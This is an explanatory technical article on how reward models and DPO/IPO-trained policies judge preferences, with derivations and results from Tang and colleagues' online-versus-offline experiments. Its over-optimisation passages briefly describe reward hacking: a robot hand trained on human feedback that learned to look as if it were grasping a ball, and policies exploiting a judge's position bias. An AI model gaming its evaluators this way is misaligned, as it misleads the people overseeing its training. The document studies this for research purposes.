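# How accurately reward models and policies judge preferences during reinforcement learning

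## Preference data, reward models and policy training

Developers train a large language model first to predict text, then to imitate good example responses, and later to produce the kind of response that people prefer. For this later stage, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these picks, and developers then train the language model to score well with that second model. Since 2023, many developers have used simpler methods that train the language model directly on the picks, without a second model.

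People can label only a limited number of response pairs, so a model has to judge the other pairs that come up in training, and it can be wrong. This model may be trained separately, or it may be the language model itself, whose probabilities imply a ranking of responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds against a larger model. The separately trained model was right on roughly 70% to 90% of its training pairs, while some of the language models were no more accurate than chance.

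### From labelled pairs to a reward score

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, the response that the labeller preferred, $y_w$ (w for winning), and the response that the labeller rejected, $y_l$. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Researchers use it to measure how far the policy drifts during training, not to judge responses.

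*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the reference policy also writes the responses that people compare. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets instead. If the model that wrote those responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their reference policy on the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch between the two models.

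Labellers disagree, so a preference is a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer one response to the other. A dataset usually records only one person's choice for each pair. If 80% of people favour response A, the pair has a 20% chance of being labelled as a win for B. Even a perfect judge, which would always choose A, would match such labels only 80% of the time.

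To turn picks into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

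Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

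An explicit reward model is a network that learns to output $r(x,y)$. It is typically a language model with one extra linear layer, which produces a single number where the original network would predict the next word. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on a pair is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 point higher, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 1.31 when the loser scores 1 point higher. Training therefore raises winners' scores relative to losers' scores, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

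### Scoring one response or comparing two

A reward model scores each response separately, which forces all responses to a prompt into a single ranking. Human preferences may not fit one ranking, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *SquareχPO* (2025), a paper on private and robust offline training, lists the ability to capture such cycles as an advantage of a general preference model, which represents the probability that one response beats another without reducing it to two separate scores.

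Tang and colleagues use a judge of this second type in their performance-gap experiments. Their preference model takes the prompt and both responses as input and estimates the probability that the first response is better. Such a model can learn to favour whichever response comes first. Randomising the order during training reduced this bias but didn't remove it, and the policy could easily exploit what remained. They therefore run the model twice, with the responses in both orders, and use the sign of the difference to decide which response is better. Seeing both responses at once also makes the judge more expressive than a reward model, so comparing it with a policy's own probabilities changes more than just the training method. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model scoring single responses would have made a more controlled comparison.

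Azar and colleagues stress a second weakness of Bradley-Terry. If everyone prefers A to B, the preference probability is 1, which the formula can produce only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. Such unanimity may be rare among people, but it is automatic in a dataset with one label per pair, because there is no second label to disagree. How much harm this does depends on the training loss.

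### Two routes from the same pairs

RLHF in its standard form looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term rewards responses that the judge rates highly. The second penalises distance from the reference policy, measured by the KL divergence (defined below), and the constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

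Online training first fits a proxy, which is a reward or preference model, to the labelled pairs. The policy then generates two responses to a prompt, the proxy labels one the winner, and the policy updates on that pair. This cycle repeats, so the responses that the proxy compares change as the policy changes. Offline training fits the policy directly to the original labelled pairs, whose responses never change. It needs no proxy or generation step, so it takes much less compute and is much simpler to run.

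Online and offline training use the same human information, because the rewards in online training come from a proxy trained on the same preference pairs that the offline policy is trained on directly. Any advantage of online training therefore needs an explanation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantage would be expected, because new interactions provide new, true rewards.

Many RLHF systems use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the policy's own samples and has no obvious offline version. To compare the routes fairly, Tang and colleagues instead use one loss for both and change only where the responses come from. The loss belongs to a family that Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, describe. Its ingredient is the log-ratio margin

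$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

which is positive when training has raised the probability of the winner, relative to the reference policy, by a larger factor than that of the loser. Each member of the family minimises the average of $f(\beta\rho)$ for some function $f$:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses $f(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. This is the reward-model loss above with $\beta\rho$ in place of the difference in rewards, and the substitution is what allows a policy to act as a judge.
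- Identity preference optimization (IPO), the method of Azar and colleagues, uses $f(z) = (z - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$.

The IPO loss is smallest when $\beta\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so it pulls every margin towards a target of $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the performance-gap experiments, the target is 5: relative to the reference policy, the odds of the winner over the loser should rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 1.65. A larger $\beta$ thus keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (The first equation in the performance-gap paper prints the target as $\beta/2$, which would have the opposite effect and contradicts the paper's own description of $\beta$; its appendix and the original IPO derivation both give $1/(2\beta)$. *Generalized Preference Optimization* writes the loss as $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, the same method with $\beta$ on another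 scale.)

DPO has no such target. Its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which again causes trouble when labels are unanimous. Azar and colleagues take a case with two possible responses, a reference policy that gives each a 50% probability, and a label that always favours the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 100% at any value of $\beta$. IPO settles at 62% for $\beta = 1$ and at 99.3% for $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The contrast is sharpest in toy problems like this one. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that several members of the family reached similar peak quality once they had tuned $\beta$ for each.

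### Accuracy, drift and over-optimisation

All these losses are smooth stand-ins for a cruder quantity, the share of pairs that a judge gets wrong. Gradient descent cannot work on that share directly, because it does not change when a score moves slightly. Its complement is accuracy: the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response as the label. Guessing gives 50%. An invented example with four pairs, a reward model as the judge and a stronger model supplying the labels:

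| Pair | Score of A | Score of B | Judge's pick | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | A | A |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | A | A |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | B | B |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | A | B |

The judge is right on three of the four pairs, an accuracy of 75%. The near-tie in pair 2 counts as much toward this figure as the clear win in pair 1.

Published accuracy estimates can rest on few preference pairs. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy on 256 pairs from the fixed dataset, and on 64 pairs near each of ten points in an online run. For a judge whose true accuracy is 70%, sampling error alone would usually put an estimate from 256 pairs between 64% and 76%, and one from 64 pairs between 59% and 81%. Small differences between single points on their curves therefore deserve little weight.

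Accuracy also depends on both the judge and the pairs it is tested on. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two ways the test pairs can differ from the judge's training pairs. The prompts can come from another domain, or the prompts can stay the same while a different model writes the responses. Online training causes the second kind of shift because the model that writes the responses keeps changing.

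The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the policies are identical. Sampling $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeping the one the judge ranks highest produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

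*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection does, and it warns against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Tang and colleagues nevertheless compare online and offline training at equal KL. The objection is weaker in their case because both kinds of training use the same loss, but the two don't limit the policy's drift in the same way. In offline training, $\beta$ limits the margins only on responses in the dataset, so the policy can keep those margins small while changing a lot on other responses.

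Drift matters because of over-optimisation. As a policy trains against a fixed, imperfect judge, the judge's scores almost always keep rising, but quality as people would rate it rises for a while, then stalls and often falls. Quality also rises and then falls in offline training, which has no separate judge, because the policy over-fits a finite set of labels.

### A golden model in place of people

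Measuring that rise and fall requires the true preference for many responses from many versions of the policy, and human labels at that volume cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its scores as the true preferences, had it label 100,000 pairs, and used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The large model is called the gold or golden model, and researchers can query it as often as they need. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxy is much smaller than the golden model to mimic the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture fully.

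The performance-gap experiments follow this plan with an 11-billion-parameter golden preference model. It learns from the original human labels and then relabels the whole dataset, and both routes start from the new labels. The proxy and the policy have 770 million parameters each. To evaluate the finished policies, the golden model compares their responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent that trained online against the golden model itself. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this approach, with a 70-billion-parameter golden model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

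Accuracy in such an experiment is agreement with the golden model, so the golden model's mistakes count as correct. Gao and colleagues point out that the set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers pick and what they want. Their example of such a gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They add that reward models resemble one another, so results from one model imitating another may not carry over to a model imitating people. If a proxy and its golden model make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy will probably overstate how good the proxy is.

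The labels are also cleaner than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher golden score as the winner, however small the difference, so their labels have none of the disagreement found among real labellers. The 2026 experiments use both clean and noisy labels, and the noisy ones reintroduce some of that disagreement.

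## How a policy can be read as a judge of preferences

A policy outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a score. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Rafailov and colleagues connected these probabilities to a reward by writing down the policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective and solving for the reward.

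### From the training objective to an implicit reward

Both terms of the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's responses, so for a single prompt $x$ they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

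The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its actual sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

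Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response, and even estimating it is expensive. It turns out not to matter. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's:

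$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference, which is why DPO can train a policy with a reward model's loss.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function matches some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt. This constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so a policy can in principle express every ranking that a reward model can. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy.

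### The sign rule

The derivation concerns an optimal policy. To use an actual policy as a judge, Tang and colleagues put it in the optimal policy's place and compute

$$f(x,y_1,y_2) = \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The policy ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ if the score is positive and below it if the score is negative. The score leaves out the constant $\beta$ because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. It is the log-ratio margin $\rho$ from the training losses, except that computing it doesn't require knowing which response was preferred. The computation takes four log-probabilities and no text generation. It works for any policy that has a reference policy, however the policy was trained, and Tang and colleagues apply it to policies from both online and offline training.

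Suppose the two models give two responses these log-probabilities:

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −42 | −45 | 3 |
| Reference policy | −38 | −43 | 5 |
| Policy minus reference | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The score is 3 − 5 = −2, so by the sign rule the policy judges B better. The policy is still about 20 times more likely to write A than B, since $e^3 \approx 20$, but the reference policy was about 148 times more likely to. The score is negative because training cut the odds of A over B by a factor of about 7. Both responses became less probable, but A's probability fell by a larger factor.

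$\beta$ changes the confidence of the verdict but not the verdict itself. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy's predicted chance that people prefer B is 55% if $\beta = 0.1$ and 88% if $\beta = 1$.

A response's probability depends on much besides its quality. Every extra token lowers it, and so does unusual wording. The same influences affect the reference policy's probability, so the subtraction removes much of their effect. It also means that a policy identical to its reference scores every response zero. Its scores then provide no preference between two responses, even if the policy is much more likely to write one than the other.

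Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call accuracy under the sign rule "contextual preference accuracy", the share of pairs on which the policy has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, with half credit for ties. They warn that it does not establish that the policy's writing has improved, because a policy can shift the odds in the right direction and still be more likely to write the worse response, as in the example above if people prefer B.

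### Why the optimal policy is a perfect judge

Putting the optimal policy into the sign rule gives a score of

$$f^*(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Under Bradley-Terry, most people prefer $y_1$ exactly when its reward is higher, which is exactly when this score is positive. The optimal policy therefore picks the majority's choice on every pair, for any reference policy and any $\beta$.

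Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for IPO, the loss they use in their experiments. The optimal IPO policy has the same form, but with the reward replaced by a win rate, which is the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from $\mu$, the policy that generated the dataset. If the golden model's preferences follow Bradley-Terry, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against any mix of responses, so the sign rule matches the golden model on 100% of pairs.

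This result holds only if the preferences fit a single ranking, the dataset covers every possible response, and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Real training does not fully meet any of these conditions.

When preferences do not fit one ranking, the optimal IPO policy can disagree with the majority on most pairs. Suppose, for example, that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. If the dataset contains the three responses equally often, their win rates are 40% for A, 50% for B and 60% for C. The optimal IPO policy therefore ranks C first and A last, which agrees with the majority on only one of the three pairs, while the best possible ranking agrees on two.

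Preferences can violate Bradley-Terry even when they aren't circular. The formula converts each preference into log-odds, and the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. If the real figure is 80%, no set of scores reproduces all three numbers. Wills and colleagues prove that, if preferences and scores stay within fixed bounds, a mismatch of this kind keeps the DPO loss above its theoretical minimum however large the network is. Accuracy may not suffer, because the sign rule depends only on the order, which is still clearly A, B, C.

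When people disagree, it is also unclear what "better" should mean. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two types of user, the response with the higher average reward cannot be inferred from labels that don't identify the annotator. Suppose 60% of people value A above B by 2 points and 40% value B above A by 6. Under Bradley-Terry, A wins about 53% of comparisons, although B has the higher average reward. The result would be the same 53% if everyone valued A above B by 0.12 points. A policy that judges these pairs perfectly has learned which response wins more comparisons, which may not be the response that benefits people most.

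### Why trained policies fall short

The proof's least realistic assumption is coverage, which requires $\mu$ to give every possible response some probability so that the loss constrains the policy everywhere. A finite dataset contains almost none of the possible responses, and for those it leaves out, the policy's judgments depend on how the network generalises.

As evidence, Tang and colleagues took strong policies from the end of online training, had them generate both responses in every pair, relabelled the pairs with the golden model, and trained new policies offline on the result. On their reading of the theory, the new policies should have outperformed the ones that generated the data, but they were only slightly better than the reference policy and far worse than the strong policies. They conjecture that the strong policies' responses covered too little of the response space. However,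 the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The optimal policy in the formula is a reweighted version of the reference policy, so the formula guarantees an improvement over the reference policy, not over the policy that generated the data.

Exact optimisation fails for several reasons at once. The network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, the labels are a finite sample, and training stops before the minimum. Wills and colleagues give each of these its own term in a bound on the excess loss, alongside a term for preferences that violate Bradley-Terry. They then convert excess loss into lost accuracy:

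$$\text{best possible accuracy} - \text{actual accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}.$$

The DPO loss starts at 0.69. A loss 0.02 above the minimum still allows accuracy to fall 20 percentage points short of the best possible, and guaranteeing accuracy within 5 points of the best requires a loss within about 0.001 of the minimum. A low loss is therefore weak assurance that a policy judges preferences accurately, although these are worst-case figures and real policies may do better. The theorems don't give values for the separate terms for any actual language model. They also exclude pairs on which everyone agrees, so they don't cover controlled experiments in which a golden model gives a fixed verdict on every pair.

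*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of the effect of limited capacity. A policy with one parameter, $\theta$, chooses among three responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. No value of $\theta$ makes the third response more likely than both others or less likely than both. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so ranking by probability and ranking by implicit reward give the same order.

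DPO moved the probabilities to 47%, 21% and 32%. That put the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average reward below that of the untrained policy, and IPO failed in the same way. When the dataset held ten comparisons of each pair, both methods raised the average reward. When a policy cannot fit all the preferences, how closely it fits each one depends on which pairs appear most often in the data.

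### Ranking accuracy, a stricter test

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports well-known low figures for "ranking accuracy", the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Unlike the sign rule, this measure leaves out the reference policy. In the worked example, if B is the labelled winner, the policy is right under the sign rule and wrong under ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because users receive text sampled from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference.

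Even an optimal policy can fail this test. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the winner, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer B in the worked example, where the reference policy is 148 times as likely to write A as B. At $\beta = 1$, optimal training multiplies the odds of B over A by 4, so the policy is still 37 times as likely to write A, even though it ranks B higher when read as a judge. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies those odds by about a million, and B becomes much more likely than A.

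Chen and colleagues used this formula to compute a ceiling on ranking accuracy for four public models. They needed pairs with several human votes each, so they used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses. Because they didn't know every model's $\beta$, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median ceiling, with the range in brackets. The length-normalised columns use the average probability per token (a geometric mean) instead of the probability of the whole response.

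| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ceiling | Length-normalised accuracy | Length-normalised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

The ceiling can only fall as $\beta$ rises, so the median is the value at $\beta = 1$. At the smaller values of $\beta$ common in DPO, the shortfall would be at least as large.

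Much of the below-chance performance in the first column occurs because preferred responses tend to be longer, and a longer response usually has a lower total probability. Normalising for length lifts all four models just above chance, but nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the normalised figures describe the policy's behaviour less directly.

Preference training barely changed how often the models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Tulu 2's accuracy was 41.9% before DPO and 42.1% after it, or 53.2% and 53.4% with length normalisation. On one synthetic dataset, length-normalised accuracy was about 94% both before and after.

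To see why, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with models of three sizes. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly had switched to the right order by the time validation loss was lowest. Yet the loss kept falling and the log-ratio margins mostly kept growing. Under the sign rule, a growing margin counts as progress from the first step, but ranking accuracy changes only when the margin exceeds the reference policy's initial preference for the loser.

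In the worked example, with B as the winner and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, but B will not become the more probable response until the loss reaches 0.47. IPO has an even stricter limit because it trains towards a target margin, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy favours the loser by more than 148 to 1, a policy that hits this target exactly still ranks the pair wrongly.

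The reference policy ranks some pairs so strongly against the labeller's preference that training has no realistic chance of reversing the order. In one dialogue about private internet connections, the labeller preferred a long paragraph of advice to the reply "You're welcome." The reference policy's log-probabilities differed by 458 in favour of the short reply, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse that. Reversing it is probably not desirable, because any particular long paragraph is improbable even for a model that nearly always answers at length. Ranking accuracy on such a pair is therefore weak evidence of the kind of response the policy tends to write. The sign rule also picked the wrong response in at least one of three training runs, since the policy's loss on this pair averaged 3.05 across them, far above the starting value of 0.69.

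*FocalPO* (2025) is a later training method motivated by the finding that DPO seldom corrects wrong rankings. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order, while FocalPO emphasizes pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

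## Proxy models, offline policies and online policies compared as judges

Tang and colleagues found that online training generally produced better policies than offline training at the same KL divergence. One possible reason was that a separately trained proxy judges preferences more accurately than a policy does, so online training learns from more accurate judgments. To test this, they applied the sign rule to trained policies and measured the accuracy of the proxy, a policy trained offline and a policy trained online against the golden model.

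### The judges and the test pairs

The experiment covers four tasks, each with its own public dataset of labelled pairs: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's data on helpful and on harmless dialogue (two separate tasks), and chatbot answers that users of Chat Arena compared side by side. All three judges have 770 million parameters and start from supervised checkpoints of T5, a family of language models from around 2020. What separates them is their training:

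- The proxy learned from the golden labels on the dataset's pairs. Tang and colleagues stopped its training roughly when its accuracy on validation pairs levelled off.
- The offline policy learned from the same pairs and labels through the IPO loss, for 4,000 steps.
- The online policy used the same loss for the same number of steps, but on pairs of its own responses, which the proxy labelled. The golden labels influenced it only through the proxy.

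A full run processes 128,000 pairs, 32 per step. Tang and colleagues tuned the settings on summarisation and reused them for the other tasks, although the harmlessness task needed fewer steps.

The dataset test measured how many of 256 pairs drawn from the relabelled dataset a policy ranked the same way as the golden model. Repeating the test during training produced a curve that shows whether the policy became a better or worse judge of a fixed kind of pair.

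The stream test instead keeps the judges fixed and changes the pairs. An online run produces a long sequence of response pairs, from the starting policy's output to the trained policy's. Tang and colleagues took 64 pairs from near each of ten checkpoints, about 400 steps apart, and used the golden model to judge each pair. They then used these pairs to test the proxy and two policies that had completed their 4,000 steps. The early pairs resemble the dataset because the starting policy learned from both the preferred and the rejected responses in it, while the late pairs come from a policy that has drifted from that starting point.

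A third test asks whether a policy can rank pairs that it has just written itself.

### Accuracy on the dataset and on the stream

| Judge | Pairs from the dataset | Pairs from an online run | Its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | about 70–90% | generally the most accurate, but declining | not applicable |
| Offline policy | rises from chance to 60–70% | less accurate than the proxy | about chance |
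| Online policy | stays around or below 50% | less accurate than the proxy | about chance |

Each range in the dataset column covers the results across tasks. Tang and colleagues plot the stream results without giving values, but they describe the proxy's lead over both policies as generally significant. They attribute the proxy's decline to the growing distance between the stream and the pairs the proxy was trained on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly reports that some reward models are accurate on a public dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs.

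The dataset column mixes training accuracy with accuracy on unseen data. Tang and colleagues used only the training split of each dataset, so the proxy and the offline policy are ranking pairs they trained on. The same pairs are new to the online policy, which never trained on the dataset's labels. Some of the gap between the two policies therefore comes from this difference.

That makes the offline policy's 60–70% look worse. The golden model always labels a given pair the same way, so a judge that had fitted its training data completely would score 100%. Neither disagreement between labellers nor poor generalisation to new pairs can explain the missing 30 to 40 points. After 4,000 steps the policy had not fitted the preferences in its own training data. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, in which a policy judges perfectly only at the exact minimum of the loss.

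Tang and colleagues call the stream out-of-distribution because its responses drift away from the dataset on which the proxy and the offline policy trained. The online policy had the advantage of training on pairs of this kind, but it still ranked them less accurately than the proxy that had supplied its labels.

Part of that shortfall is expected because the policy learns from the proxy rather than from the golden model. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy agrees with the proxy on 75% of pairs, the proxy agrees with the golden model on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The policy then agrees with the golden model when both of these agreements hold or both fail, which happens on $0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 65\%$ of pairs. A policy that copied the proxy perfectly would have been equally accurate, so the online policy's lower accuracy means that it had not fully learned the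 proxy's preferences.

### Why online training need not produce a good judge of fixed pairs

Online and offline training use the same loss, but only offline training yields a policy that can classify the dataset. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the pairs used in the loss. In offline training the pairs are fixed, so each update that improves the ranking of some of them brings the policy closer to ranking the whole dataset. In online training, the distribution the policy is learning to rank changes as soon as the policy gets slightly better at ranking one batch. A network of limited capacity may therefore never become accurate on any fixed set of pairs, even while it moves probability towards better responses.

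The drift in the data may be only part of the reason. Tang and colleagues also tracked a policy trained offline on a shuffled copy of the online stream, so the kinds of response no longer shifted as training went on. They describe ordinary offline training as significantly more accurate on the dataset than "the other experimental settings", which seems to include this one. If so, removing the drift did not make the policy a good judge of the dataset, and training on different responses with the proxy's labels matters at least as much as the drift.

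More surprisingly, neither online nor offline policies ranked pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance throughout training. Unfamiliar responses cannot explain this for the online policy, because it had been training on pairs from only slightly earlier versions of itself.

The loss seems at first to work against such a failure. Expanding the IPO loss gives

$$\left(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \beta^2\rho^2 - \beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

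The term $-\beta\rho$ rewards a larger margin between winner and loser. Accuracy on the policy's own samples is the share of sampled pairs on which $\rho$ is positive, with the golden model choosing the winner, so raising the average margin is a rough substitute for raising accuracy. But an update affects accuracy by changing both the margins on the pairs in the batch and which pairs the policy will sample next. Online IPO optimises the margins and ignores the effect on sampling. Tang and colleagues therefore see no guarantee that this accuracy will rise during training, and in their runs it did not.

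They conclude that all their policies are probably far from optimal, since an optimal policy would rank its own samples correctly. The proxy's mistakes do not seem to be enough to explain the policies' errors. If the proxy's preferences fit a single ranking, a policy that was optimal for them would order every pair as the proxy does, and so would match the golden model equally often. A policy with chance accuracy could then be optimal only if the proxy was also at chance on those samples, and the stream results give little reason to think it was, at least for most of the run.

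An online policy improves even though its scores don't accurately rank either the dataset's pairs or pairs of its own samples. One possible explanation is that it does well at comparing old responses with new ones, which neither test measures. The dataset test compares only old responses, and the test on the policy's own samples compares only new ones.

On such mixed pairs the sign rule would probably favour the new response. The average log-ratio over a policy's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is positive once the policy has moved. On the dataset's winning responses, Tang and colleagues found that the average log-ratio falls during training, so those responses become less probable than they were under the reference policy. Suppose training has moved probability from a mediocre kind of response to a better kind, and has shuffled the odds within each kind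 at random. The policy then scores 50% on pairs of two old responses and 50% on pairs of two new ones, but it ranks nearly every mixed pair correctly, and its writing has clearly improved. Whether the T5 policies behaved like this is unknown, but the example shows that chance accuracy on both tests is compatible with real progress. (The relation between a policy's accuracy as a judge and its win rate gets its own section below.)

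### How much the measurements can support

For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points for each accuracy measurement on a stream curve and about 6 percentage points in the dataset test. Two measurements on the same stream curve therefore have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

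The ordering of the judges is much better supported than the exact shape of the decline. The ten checkpoints together contain 640 pairs per task, so the average gap between two judges has a margin of error of about 5 points. A steady decline of about 11 points from the first checkpoint to the last would be detectable on a single task, and Tang and colleagues ran several.

For the online policy also, any measured accuracy between 44% and 56% on 256 pairs from the dataset is consistent with guessing. A result slightly below 50% is therefore not good evidence that the policy has learned preferences backwards, or that reversing its verdicts would produce a useful judge.

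In the self-ranking test, a small sample could hide a real ability to beat chance, and Tang and colleagues give no separate sample size for this test. If they used 64 pairs, as at each checkpoint of the stream, a policy that was right 60% of the time would fail to reach significance more often than not. With 256 pairs, it would usually reach significance. The result rules out policies that are highly accurate on their own samples, but perhaps not policies with a modest ability to rank them.

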